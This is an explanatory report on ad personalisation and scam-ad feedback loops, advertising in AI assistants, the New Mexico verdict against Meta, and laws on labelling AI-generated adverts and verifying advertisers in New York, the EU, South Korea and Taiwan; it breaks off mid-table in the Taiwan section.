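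## The data collected to personalise feeds and adverts

Meta's system for personalising adverts treats a click as a sign of interest, which is why people who click on scam ads tend to see more of them. Such systems use a detailed record of each user, much of it from outside the app.

### What platforms collect

Suppose a woman called Ana uses a free social network and is thinking of buying a winter coat. The platform can learn about her in at least seven ways:

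| Data | How the platform gets it | What it might learn about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | The app times how long each post stays on her screen | She stops at pictures of coats |
| Clicks | The app records what she taps | She opened an advert for a closing-down sale |
| Purchases elsewhere | Shops report them through tracking code | She bought boots on Tuesday |
| Location | Her phone shares it, or the platform estimates it from her internet address | She lives somewhere cold |
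| Contacts | She or her friends upload an address book | Her sister likes the same shops |
| Brokers' records | The platform or an advertiser buys them from companies that compile personal data | She has just moved house |
| Conversations with an AI assistant | She types questions into a chatbot | She wants wool that doesn't itch |

The tracking code is a few lines that a shop copies from the platform into its own website. When Ana opens a page or pays for something, the code sends the platform the type of event, the product, the price and something that identifies her, such as a browser cookie or a scrambled version of her email address. The platform scrambles its own users' addresses with the same formula and looks for a match. If Ana's browser blocks the code, the shop's server can send the same information directly.

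In December 2020, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered nine companies, including the owners of Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Reddit, to explain how they handled data. Its 2024 staff report, *A Look Behind the Screens*, found that companies gathered data about people without accounts as well as users, bought more from brokers, and could keep much of it indefinitely. Some companies didn't delete everything when users asked them to. People had little or no way to keep their data out of the automated systems that choose posts and adverts.

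The companies had to answer, so their responses are better evidence than their public privacy policies. But the responses mostly describe 2019 and 2020, and the report rarely identifies which company did what. The staff asked Congress to pass a national privacy law, but it had not done so by the end of 2025. Around twenty states have their own privacy laws, which generally let residents opt out of targeted advertising.

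### How the data become a prediction

The platform's software predicts Ana's click-through rate for an advert by learning from millions of past showings which features of a person are associated with clicks on which adverts.

In a much simplified example, suppose 0.65% of all users click on a coat advert. The software estimates that the odds of a click are three times as high for people who visited a coat shop's website in the past week, and one and a half times as high for people who linger over pictures of coats. Ana has done both, so her predicted click-through rate is about 2.9%. If the shop bids $2.00 a click, its score in the ad auction is $13 per thousand showings for an average user and about $57 for Ana.

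If Ana then buys a coat from another shop and its tracking code reports the sale, the software might cut her odds by 90%. The score drops below $6, so the advert will probably disappear from her feed. Real systems use far more features and don't need a rule for each one. They typically turn each user and each advert into a long list of numbers, then adjust the numbers until each user's list matches those of the adverts they click on.

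The platform also uses these records to help order the posts Ana sees. Suppose it gives a post one point for each second it expects her to watch, plus 20 points multiplied by the chance that she shares it. A coat video with an expected eight seconds and a 3% chance of a share gets 8.6 points. A friend's holiday photo with five seconds and a 10% chance gets 7.0, so the coat video comes first. If she watches it, the platform has more evidence that she wants a coat, and that evidence is just as good if the coat is AI-generated and nobody sells it.

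### What one click on a fake shop does

A click on a fake shop's advert enters the record like any other click. Suppose the platform estimates how often Ana clicks on false boutiques' adverts by combining her own history with 400 earlier showings to similar people, who clicked four times:

predicted click-through rate = (4 + Ana's clicks) ÷ (400 + showings to Ana)

The prediction starts at 1%. The boutiques bid $1.40 a click, so they score $14.00 per thousand showings. The best honest rival's score varies evenly between $10 and $20 from slot to slot, so the boutiques win 40% of Ana's slots. Here is what happens after she has seen ten of their adverts:

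| | Predicted click-through rate | Boutiques' score | Share of Ana's slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ten adverts | 1.00% | $14.00 | 40% |
| After ten, with no click | 0.98% | $13.66 | 37% |
| After ten, with one click | 1.22% | $17.07 | 71% |

If Ana sees twelve adverts on each visit, one click raises the number from false boutiques to between eight and nine, about twice as many as if she had ignored them. Even if she never clicks on another, the predicted chance of a click takes about 14 visits to fall back to 1%. Over those visits she sees about 90 of these adverts, compared with just under 50 for a user who never clicked. If the predictions are right, there is a 63% chance that she clicks again within those 14 visits.

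This can happen even if the platform doesn't know the boutiques are fake and Ana didn't believe they were real. She may have clicked to check whether the shop was real. Reuters did not report how large the effect is on Facebook, and people who click on scam ads might see more of them anyway if fraudsters already target people like them.

A penalty bid gives the least protection to people who have clicked. If the platform divides the boutiques' scores by 1.4, the boutiques score at most $10.00 for users who haven't clicked and win none of their ad slots. For Ana, who has clicked, they score $12.20 and still win 22% of slots.

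If Ana buys something, the feedback becomes more useful to the fraudster. The fake boutique's tracking code reports the purchase to the platform, which then looks for more people like her. A campaign optimised for purchases can therefore end up targeting the people who are easiest to deceive, even if nobody intended it to.

The platform could break this loop by deleting clicks on adverts it later finds to be fraudulent. It could also give much more weight to complaints. However, the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta failed to give users adequate tools for reporting scam adverts.

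### Conversations with AI assistants

People often tell an AI assistant things that a platform would otherwise have to guess. A platform might guess from a shopper's clicks that she wants a coat. If she types "I need a warm coat by Friday for under $60", she also reveals her budget and deadline, which would be useful to both an honest shop and a fake one with a countdown clock.

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise posts and adverts from that December. In its example, someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and adverts for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics to choose adverts. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Elsewhere, people could opt out only by not using the assistant.

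Other companies put adverts next to the answers. Qiu and Mei compared what the main services officially said about adverts in May 2026:

| Service | Adverts or shopping features |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled adverts below answers for some users of the Free and Go plans; other paid plans carry none |
| Microsoft Copilot | Adverts below the answer, chosen using the whole conversation, with a sentence explaining the connection |
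| Google's AI Overviews | Adverts above, below and in some countries within the AI-written summary |
| Meta AI | Helps people find products; no paid placement disclosed, but conversations affect adverts in Meta's other apps |
| Perplexity | Product listings and direct purchases; advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | No adverts, and a promise that advertisers will not influence answers |

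These are the companies' own descriptions, and no outsider has checked them all. OpenAI says adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It chooses adverts mainly by their relevance to the conversation, but can also use past chats and earlier responses to adverts. Ana's click on a fake boutique could therefore also affect what she sees in an assistant, depending on how well the company checks its advertisers. Qiu and Mei found no official description of paid adverts in several other assistants, including Grok, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini app.

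AI firms carry adverts partly to cover their costs. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla (2026), in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, cite estimates that only about 11 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users paid for it. In their four experiments with 1,063 people, offering one full-featured plan with adverts attracted free users but also tempted subscribers to downgrade. Offering a second such plan, with a small fee and fewer adverts, kept more subscribers while still attracting free users. Participants only stated their intentions, so they may act differently when the adverts appear.

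Assistants are also attractive places to advertise. Qiu and Mei cite an analysis of 973 online shops, in which visitors who came from unpaid links in ChatGPT were more likely to buy than visitors who came from paid adverts on social networks. Part of the reason is probably that a person who asks an assistant which coat to buy is closer to buying one than a person scrolling through a feed.

A labelled advert below an answer is fairly easy to recognise. Qiu and Mei worry more about payments that change the answer itself, and they define commercial influence as

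chance that the assistant recommends a product with the payment − chance that it would have done so without it

Suppose a coat brand pays for recommendations, and an assistant then recommends it to 30% of people who ask, instead of the 20% it would have without the payment. The payment's influence is ten percentage points. Nobody can see this in a single conversation, because the assistant might have recommended the brand anyway. An auditor would have to compare the assistant's answers with and without the payment's effect, and only the company that runs the assistant can produce both sets. The paper found no company that publicly described selling this kind of influence, but it cites experiments in which people often failed to notice adverts included in a chatbot's answers.

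### The New Mexico verdict

On 25 September 2026, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had wilfully misled the public about how it handled data. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* counts 26 occasions, some of which concerned hate speech and misinformation rather than privacy. The state brought the case after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data that a personality quiz had collected from about 87 million Facebook profiles.

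Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a signed judgment of 21 October, according to the Dispute Index's summary in *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026). Meta did not settle this case. Its quarterly report also describes a penalty imposed by the court and says the company will appeal, according to Rijo's *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (2026).

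The confusion probably comes from a separate agreement in August. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) says 48 other states settled for $18 billion and links that settlement to Cambridge Analytica. Rijo's account of the quarterly report gives a total of up to $18.59 billion, nearly all of it for claims about teenagers' mental health and only about $500 million for privacy claims.

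The judge found that Facebook's promise that users controlled their data was false. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook said it would tell users when apps had misused their data, but it notified them about only two apps out of thousands (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). The judgment also quotes an email in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook should give people a chance to change their privacy settings "but obviously don't encourage it". The judge concluded that the statements were part of "a coherent strategy designed to mislead the public" (Picchi, *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion to New Mexico for misleading consumers*).

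The penalty is so large because the jury counted a separate violation for each person a misleading statement was expected to reach. For some statements it counted 2.1 million violations, roughly the state's whole population. The total was 43,899,720 deceptive practices. At the legal maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty came to $219.5 billion, which the judge cut to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation.

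Meta objects that the jury never found that any New Mexican saw the statements or suffered harm from them, and that people who didn't use Facebook shouldn't count. Winning the second point might not help much, because even if an appeal court halved the number of violations, the maximum penalty would still be more than four times the award. Meta also argues that the penalty is unconstitutionally large, and had asked for one of no more than $3.45 billion. Legal experts think Meta has a strong basis for a reduction, according to *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Jones, 2026).

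Schuettler (2026) reports in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* that jurors also rejected some of the state's claims, including one about removing COVID-19 misinformation. The appeal could take three or four years, and if the award stands, Meta would owe interest of $3.75 billion a year.

The verdict may change how Meta describes its data collection more than the collection itself, because New Mexico's law punishes deception. A platform can avoid a similar penalty by describing its data practices accurately, without changing them. The judge has not yet decided whether to order changes, such as the independent monitor that the state wants.

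### Consent in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to have a legal basis for collecting or using personal data, which for personalised advertising is usually consent. The Digital Markets Act, which applies to the largest platforms, also requires them to get consent before combining people's data across their services, and to offer those who refuse a less personalised but equivalent service.

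In November 2023, Meta began asking Europeans either to accept tracking or to pay for Facebook and Instagram without adverts. According to a timeline in The Current, an advertising news site, the European Commission reached a preliminary view in June 2024 that this choice broke the law. Meta cut the price that November and added a free version with adverts that were less personalised. The Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 and continued to examine the new version.

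The dispute led to a further change, which the European Commission (2025) announced in December. From January 2026, Meta would let people choose between sharing all their data for fully personalised adverts and sharing less for more limited personalisation. The Commission said it would monitor the effects.

"Less personalised" adverts still use some personal data. Meta's November 2024 version used the user's age, gender and location, what they viewed during that session, and how they had responded to adverts. If responses to adverts still count, someone who chose the limited option could still see more adverts for fake shops after clicking on one. Without that data, the false boutiques in the example would win 40% of Ana's slots instead of 71%, so people who have clicked before would be better protected but would still see the boutiques.

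The Digital Services Act, another EU law, bans platforms from using sensitive data, such as health or religion, to target adverts, and from profiling children to choose which adverts they see. It also requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. In July 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram broke this law through designs that encourage addictive use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists personalised recommendations among these features, along with infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications. This finding concerns how platforms use data to hold attention, whereas the consent dispute was mainly about adverts.

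### Whether personalisation helps shoppers and small sellers

Platforms argue that personal data make adverts more relevant and let small businesses find customers they couldn't otherwise afford to reach. Simple arithmetic supports this argument. Suppose a shop makes coats for very tall people, and only one person in 500 might want one. If the platform shows the advert at random and charges $10 per thousand showings, the shop pays $5 to reach each likely customer. If the platform can use its data to pick a group in which one person in 20 might want the coat, the cost falls to 20 cents. A large clothing chain that sells something for everyone gains much less from this targeting.

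The best evidence for this argument is a randomised experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram, which Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues describe in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*. They compared normal advert delivery with delivery that didn't use the data shops send through tracking code. Without that data, the median cost of gaining a customer rose by roughly a third, and small advertisers seemed to lose the most. Some of the researchers worked at Meta, but the experiment measured extra purchases rather than clicks, which makes it a much better test than most of those on generated adverts.

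The experiment leaves some doubt about how much small sellers would lose under a general ban, because it removed the data from only part of each campaign. If every advertiser lost the data at once, bids would probably fall, and cheaper slots would make up for some of the lost accuracy. As with cheap AI images, some of the small advertisers who benefit from the data may also be fake shops.

An advert can be relevant without being a good deal. Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2023), in *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, compared products from adverts targeted at their participants with alternatives from ordinary search results. The advertised products tended to cost more and to come from lower-rated sellers. This may be because sellers with wider margins can outbid others for advertising space.

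Some evidence also suggests that less tracking means less fraud. In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and most people refused. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) found that complaints of financial fraud then fell more in American neighbourhoods with more iPhone users. A 10% higher share of iPhone users was associated with a fall of about 3% in complaints. The complaints covered financial fraud in general, including the misuse of leaked data, so the study can't show how many people avoided fake shops because they were no longer shown the shops' adverts.

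## Laws that require labels on generated advertising or ban some of it

Privacy laws limit what an advertiser can learn about Ana. In 2026, New York, the European Union and South Korea also began requiring some advertisers to tell viewers when AI made all or part of an advert. That November, South Korea began banning adverts in which an AI-generated expert recommends a food, drug or cosmetic.

### What older law already covers

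It is unlawful to lie about a product in an advert, whatever tool made the advert. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, so a regulator doesn't have to show that they influenced anyone's decision to buy. The list includes falsely claiming that a shop is about to close, as many of the false boutiques did, or that an offer will end very soon, for example by using a countdown clock that restarts when it runs out. Fake consumer reviews have been on the list since 2022.

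In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 prohibits businesses from creating or buying reviews and testimonials by people who don't exist. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation. A business that advertises a robot puppy with a testimonial from an AI-generated grandmother would probably break this rule, even if the toy works.

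Five months before the ban, South Korean officials used an older law against a company that advertised with an AI-generated doctor. In June 2026, the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety referred the company, a food distributor, to prosecutors for breaking the food advertising law, according to Asia Business Daily's *Distributor Referred to Prosecution for Exaggerated Advertising with AI-Generated Fake Doctor*. The company had advertised ordinary food on social media as a way to reduce "body age". Seoul Shinmun's *누구나 속을 수밖에…유튜브 ‘AI 가짜 의사’로 81억원 매출 올린 업체* (2026) reports that it sold 650,000 units in nine months for 8.1 billion won.

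The new laws therefore add little when a seller has plainly lied about a product. They matter more when an advert uses AI but makes no false claim about the goods, as when a generated model wears a real coat. They may also help when a missing label is easier to prove than a false claim.

### The three sets of rules

| | New York | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 9 June 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 1 June 2026 for labels, 27 November 2026 for the first bans |
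| What triggers the duty | A realistic synthetic performer | A generated picture, sound or video that could pass for real | A generated person who endorses a product |
| Who must comply | The seller that creates the advert, if it knows about the performer | The business that decides to use AI, and the maker of the AI tool | The advertiser |
| Notice | Conspicuous, in the advert | Clear, from the first time someone sees or hears it | A "virtual figure" label |
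| Main exemptions | Audio adverts, and AI used only to translate a human performer | Minor edits, obvious fantasy, and backgrounds that don't mislead | Food adverts that use AI without a fake expert are outside the ban |
| Penalty | $1,000, then $5,000 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | For breaking the ban, suspension of business, advertising or sales |
| Duty on a platform that only carries the advert | None | None under the AI Act | No clear duty under the AI law |

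The New York law is six months old and the European duty is four months old, so it is too early to judge either by how many penalties authorities have imposed. South Korea has more of an enforcement record, mostly under its older laws.

### New York

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) applies the duty to a computer-made figure intended to look like a human performer who is "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) points out that the duty depends on whether the advert contains such a figure, not on whether it misleads anyone. An honest shop must therefore label a picture of its coat on a generated model, but a generated picture of the coat alone needs no label, even if the shop is passing off polyester as wool.

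The law clearly covers a video of a generated hatmaker talking about retirement. It is less certain to cover a still picture of an invented couple standing outside their boutique, because it refers to a "performance" and the couple are only standing.

New York's law requires disclosure only from a business that deals in a product or service, creates an advert for it, and has "actual knowledge" of the synthetic performer. This leaves some doubt about who must disclose when an agency makes the advert, because the agency doesn't sell the product and the shop that does may not know the performer is synthetic. Neumann (2026), in *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law*, says that several provisions remain open to interpretation.

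Advertising tools create a similar problem. In Horwitz's test, Meta's system offered variants with AI-generated people the advertiser had not asked for. A seller who approved such a batch without checking it could argue that it didn't know what was in it.

The statute exempts the medium that carries the advert from liability. The exemption lists newspapers, magazines, television, streaming services and billboards, but not social networks or search engines. It almost certainly covers those too, because the list begins "including, but not limited to". Another clause preserves Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content. The statute doesn't address a platform whose own tool generated the performer, though such a platform could also argue that it isn't the business selling the advertised product.

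The statute requires a "conspicuous" notice but prescribes no wording, size or position. It also does not define a single violation, and the penalty depends on that definition. Suppose a boutique runs 2,500 adverts, about as many as Avery & Rose did, all with an unlabelled synthetic performer. It owes $1,000 if the whole campaign is one violation, but about $12.5 million if each advert is a separate violation.

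New York's law requiring disclosure of synthetic performers gives buyers no express right to sue. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* infers that the state's attorney general or another state authority would probably enforce it. The National Law Review suggests that buyers might try to base a claim on a missing label under section 349, New York's older law on deceptive practices, which does let them sue.

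### Hidden marks and visible labels in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the company that makes an AI tool, called the provider, and the business that uses it, called the deployer. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the provider must mark the tool's output in a form that software can read. A platform or shopper with the right software can then check where a picture came from, but the mark is not visible to someone scrolling through a feed.

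Under the EU AI Act, the deployer must add a label that people can see or hear if the content is a "deep fake". It can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, or put the label in its terms of use or behind a menu. The Commission has proposed "AI-generated" icons for this purpose (Orrick, *EU AI Act*, 2026). Businesses can follow a voluntary code of practice, finished in June, to show that they comply.

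The duty to add visible labels began on 2 August. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* explains that a late amendment gave providers whose tools were already on the market until 2 December to add hidden marks. Deployers don't have to label deep fakes made before August, so a boutique can keep running a video it made in July of its invented owners without breaking Article 50.

The Act defines a deep fake as AI content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Read literally, this leaves out an invented shopkeeper who doesn't resemble any existing person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "existing" to include anyone or anything that could plausibly exist. The definition covers most of the false boutiques' presenters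 only if that interpretation is right. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree.

The guidelines apply the definition to several kinds of advert:

- A real car against a generated background is not a deep fake if the advert doesn't mislead people about the car.
- A generated picture of a product is a deep fake if it could mislead people about the product's appearance, for example by making it look more appealing than it is.
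- A realistic synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product needs the full label, not the lighter notice allowed for creative works.
- Generated mice arguing about cheese in an advert need no label, because nobody will think they are real.

An honest seller who puts a snowy street behind a photograph of a real coat therefore needs no visible label, although the image generator would probably have to add a hidden mark. Sellers need to label a product picture only if it makes the product look better than it is. Some of these pictures are lawful, but others already break consumer law, and the Commission says that labelling a misleading advert doesn't make it legal.

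When an agency makes an advert, the deployer is whoever decides whether and how to use AI. A company that orders an advert and leaves those decisions to the agency is not a deployer, so the agency must add the label. If the company tells the agency to use an AI-generated model, it has probably become a deployer too. The agency's employees aren't separate deployers, and the agency keeps its duty even if it hires a freelancer. A small shop that uses Meta's image generator would normally be the deployer, with Meta as the provider.

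A platform that only carries other people's adverts is neither a provider nor a deployer under the AI Act. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve hidden marks, but the Act doesn't require them to. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms may put prominent labels on deceptive pictures as one way to reduce serious risks, whether or not the pictures were made with AI.

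The duty also applies to foreign advertisers if they direct their adverts to the EU or foresee that the adverts will appear there, according to Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm. In principle, this includes many of the false boutiques, but national authorities do most of the enforcement, and they would have the same difficulty identifying sellers as the British regulator whose ruling named "person(s) unknown".

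A large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small or medium-sized business, the maximum is whichever is lower, so a boutique with a turnover of €500,000 could be fined at most €15,000.

### South Korea's labels and its ban on fake experts

South Korea's competition authority, the Korea Fair Trade Commission, changed its rules on endorsements to cover AI-generated people. Financial News' *Don't Be Fooled by AI Doctors... Ads Must Now Label 'Virtual Figures'* (2026) reports that adverts featuring them must carry a "virtual figure" label. Chambers' *KFTC Amends Regulations and Guidelines on AI Related Advertising* reports that in June the commission also proposed requiring businesses to substantiate advertising claims that involve AI.

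In October, the authority published draft guidelines that apply the existing advertising law to 16 examples. *공정위, ‘AI 워싱’ 광고 기준 마련…가상후기·딥페이크도 판단 대상* (류, 2026) describes one in which a generated plastic surgeon credits an ordinary food with removing aged cells. In another, a fake version of a real investment expert promises high returns. The guidelines will not be legally binding even when final. Like the European guidelines, they treat a generated background as less important than a generated picture that seems to show how a product performs. Such a picture needs a clear disclosure.

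South Korea is banning ads for food, drugs and cosmetics that feature AI-generated experts, even if the ads are labelled. The Korea Times' *Korea to ban ads on food, drugs, cosmetics featuring AI-generated experts* (2026) reports that the ban takes effect in stages from 27 November. President Lee Jae-myung's warning that day also mentioned medical devices, according to 박 (2026), in *李대통령 "식품·의약품·화장품, AI 가짜 의사 광고 시 영업정지*.

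The food law prohibits adverts that use realistic AI voices, pictures or video in a way that could make people think an expert is recommending the product. The wording leaves unclear whether a very prominent label would make such an advert legal by making that mistake unlikely. But people may trust an AI-generated doctor in a white coat despite a label, which is a good reason to ban such figures rather than just require labels on them.

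Marketplaces have started to enforce the ban against their own sellers. 윤 (2026) reports in *'AI 가짜 의사' 광고 금지 앞두고…이커머스 셀러 관리 시험대* that Gmarket searches listings for phrases such as "recommended by doctors", including words inside pictures. It is also checking products listed before the law took effect. Naver, another large marketplace, bars virtual experts from product pages and requires sellers to label other AI content on food pages. It doesn't check pages before they go up, but it can suspend sellers who repeatedly break the rules.

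Three days before the ban began, Gmarket had found no violations. Sellers may have already removed the fake doctors, or the search may have missed them. Sellers may also have put the doctors in social media adverts that link to their product pages, rather than on the pages themselves. According to 윤's report, these outside adverts are the main difficulty.

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, requires AI businesses to label generated output, but it sets no clear duty for social networks and streaming services to keep the label on. Park Ji-yeon, a technology lawyer, makes this criticism in *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백…”별도 법률로 규율해야* (홍, 2026) and wants a separate law for platforms. A label can disappear if someone crops or re-uploads a video, and it is then unclear who is responsible.

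The government had already announced a plan in December 2025 to require people who upload AI content to declare it, and platforms to tell them how, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Block Fake AI Doctor Ads... Introducing 'AI-Generated Content Labeling System'*. Park's criticism eleven months later suggests that the law still lacks a clear rule. The science ministry is due to discuss changes to the AI Basic Act at a public hearing this month.

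South Korea's enforcement so far has mainly involved products. Besides the distributor it referred to prosecutors, the food ministry identified 11 companies in June for falsely advertising foods as treatments for vertigo or tinnitus. Some used AI images (Kim, 2026, *Firms used celebrity videos, AI images to falsely market regular food*). But Financial News' *Cured by Honey Just Before Dialysis at 67* (2026) reported in July that the authorities had not detected or penalised any YouTube health videos with fake AI doctors that year. Such a channel may sell nothing and earn its money from the adverts around its videos, which would put it outside a law on food advertising. The competition authority plans to inspect adverts with virtual people in 2027 (김, 2026, *AI 이용자 10명 중 7명 거래 과정서 불만·피해…공정위, 내년 가상인물 광고 점검*).

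### One advert in three places

Suppose a small company sells herbal tea and hires an agency to advertise it. The agency uses AI to make a video in which a woman in a white coat recommends the tea for sore joints. A happy customer then drinks it next to a packet that looks bigger than the real one. Neither person exists. The video runs on Instagram in December 2026 without an AI label.

| Part of the video | New York | European Union | South Korea |
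|---|---|---|---|
| Generated doctor | Needs a label | Needs a label | Banned |
| Generated customer | Needs a label | Needs a label | Needs a "virtual figure" label |
| Generated packet that looks bigger than the real one | No label | Needs a label | Needs disclosure under the draft guidelines |
| Generated kitchen | No label | Hidden mark only | Probably no label |

In New York, the tea company could owe $1,000 if it knew that the people were generated. If the agency never told the company, perhaps nobody owes anything. In the EU, the agency is responsible unless the tea company made the decisions about AI. If the agency is a small firm with a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine is €60,000. In South Korea, the tea company could have to stop advertising or selling. Instagram, which carries the video, has no clear duty to label it in any of the three places.

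If the agency adds a large, clear label, the video satisfies New York's synthetic performer law and Article 50, even though the doctor is still invented and the tea may do nothing for joints. Of the new rules, only South Korea's ban is likely to stop the video. Older law could stop it everywhere if the company has no evidence for its claim. The EU has long prohibited health claims for food that refer to an individual doctor's recommendation, so the video would be unlawful there even if the doctor were real.

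If the agency replaces the generated doctor with a human actor in a white coat, the New York label requirement and the Korean ban no longer apply to that part of the video. The video deceives viewers in the same way, but only the older laws protect them.

### Whether only honest sellers will label

The main objection to these laws is that honest advertisers will obey them and lose customers, while fraudsters will ignore them, since people who take money for products that don't exist are unlikely to label their ads.

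The New York penalty gives a dishonest seller little reason to comply. The false boutique in the earlier example makes $10.80 on each coat, or $10,800 on a thousand. If a label reduces its sales by 42%, as the click rates in the Google test suggest for a generated advert, labelling costs it about $4,500. A single $1,000 penalty would cost less, even if the boutique were certain to be caught. With a $5,000 penalty, labelling would make financial sense only if the boutique expected at least a 91% chance of being caught. If each advert counts as a separate violation, the total penalties could far exceed the loss from labelling, but only for a seller that the state can find.

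An honest shop bears the full cost of a labelling law. Labelled adverts in the Google test got 31.5% fewer clicks than human-made ones, so the shop has a reason to avoid the label by hiring a human model. But then it loses the savings that make generated adverts useful to small businesses.

Partial compliance can also mislead viewers. Imagine 100 adverts, of which 60 show real people, 30 are honest but use generated people, and 10 are frauds that use generated people. Before the law, all 100 are unlabelled and 10% are frauds. If only the honest sellers label their generated adverts, 70 remain unlabelled and 14% of those are frauds. Viewers who assume that an unlabelled advert shows a real person will be right more often, but the advert is also more likely to be a fraud.

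One reply is that many people who mislead shoppers aren't anonymous criminals. The Korean distributor was an identifiable company with sales of about 900 million won a month. A one-month suspension would cost it far more than a New York fine, so such a company has good reason to comply. The objection is strongest for sellers who can close a website and open another the next day.

A label rule could also make cases easier to prove. An official who wants to show that a coat is the wrong fabric has to buy one and wait for it to arrive, but a missing label is visible immediately. The official still has to show that AI generated the person in the ad, which detection tools can't always do, and in New York also has to show what the seller knew. Europe's hidden marks should help to prove the use of AI, unless the fraudster has avoided them.

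The burden on honest sellers depends on how a legislature writes the rule. New York requires a label for every synthetic performer, even one modelling a real coat. The European guidelines exempt harmless backgrounds and minor edits, and the Korean ban applies only to fake experts, whom honest sellers don't need.

Some dishonest sellers label their adverts where few people will look, such as at the bottom of Nola Rene's sweater advert. New York's "conspicuous" standard and the EU's rule against notices that people can easily overlook should both rule out such placement. But even a shopper who saw a prominent label would learn only that the knitter was AI-generated, not whether the sweaters were handmade.

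The most promising reply is that a rule can work even if the fraudster ignores it, as long as another company enforces it. Naver can suspend a seller without identifying the person behind it or going to court. A social network could read hidden marks and add visible labels itself, or refuse adverts with fake doctors. But if labels reduce clicks, platforms have a financial reason not to do this voluntarily.

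## Laws and lawsuits that make platforms answer for the adverts they sell

Labelling laws require little of the platforms that carry adverts. Other laws and lawsuits are meant to make platforms responsible for fraud, either by requiring them to check who is advertising or by making them pay when they don't. The best evidence so far comes from Taiwan, which has required large platforms to verify every advertiser since January 2025.

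### Taiwan's rule and its fines

Taiwan started in 2023 with a law that covered only adverts for financial products. According to the Reuters reports republished by the Pulitzer Prizes, Meta asked for more time to comply, got it, and still didn't satisfy the regulators. In July 2024, Taiwan passed the much stricter Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act.

According to *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners, the act covers Google, Meta, TikTok and the messaging app LINE. These platforms must verify who places each advert and who pays for it, and disclose both in the advert. When officials report a suspected scam, the platform has 24 hours to remove it. If it doesn't, it can be liable together with the advertiser for victims' losses. Ordinary fines run from NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about $7,000 to $345,000), and in serious cases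 the government can restrict access to the platform.

Meta's staff wrote that the company would owe $180,000 for every unverified scam ad it ran in Taiwan. Its advertising revenue there was about $1.9 billion a year, so the fines for about 10,600 such ads would have equalled a year's revenue. Taipei Times (2025) reports that the government's scans were finding more than 30,000 fake celebrity ads a week in May 2024. Staff concluded that leaving Taiwan would be cheaper than disobeying the law, and Meta hurried to verify advertisers before the deadline. This strongly supports the prediction that platforms enforce more strictly where fines are higher.

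The fines Taiwan has imposed on Meta are much smaller than the ones the company feared. According to Taipei Times, the ministry imposed the first, of NT$1 million, in May 2025 for failing to disclose who was behind two adverts, followed by NT$15 million in June over 23 similar cases and NT$2.5 million in August for missing the 24-hour deadline. The total for 2025 was about $590,000. Before the rule, Meta earned about $342 million a year in Taiwan from adverts that broke its own policies.

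In August 2026, Taiwan fined Meta another NT$10 million, half of it over the disclosure of AI-generated likenesses in adverts. Taiwan therefore holds the platform responsible for this disclosure, which New York and the EU do not. SETN's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成* reports that Meta said it had dealt with over 99% of cases in time.

Opposition legislators complain that the ministry's fines average only NT$31,000 (about $1,000) a case, according to SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*. At that rate, 10,600 scam ads would cost Meta about $11 million instead of $1.9 billion. If Meta comes to expect fines of this size, it will have much less legal incentive to keep checking ads carefully.

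### How much verification helped

Meta's own tests showed that compulsory verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported much larger falls to Reuters, of 96% for investment scam ads and 94% for ads that impersonate people. By June 2026 the falls had reached 99% and 98%, according to the ministry's *United Against Fraud* (2026).

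Both sets of figures could be right, because Meta tried to measure the effect of verification and the ministry measured everything that had changed since the worst week of 2024. The order of events matters here:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Government scans find more than 30,000 fake celebrity ads a week |
| July 2024 | The legislature passes the act |
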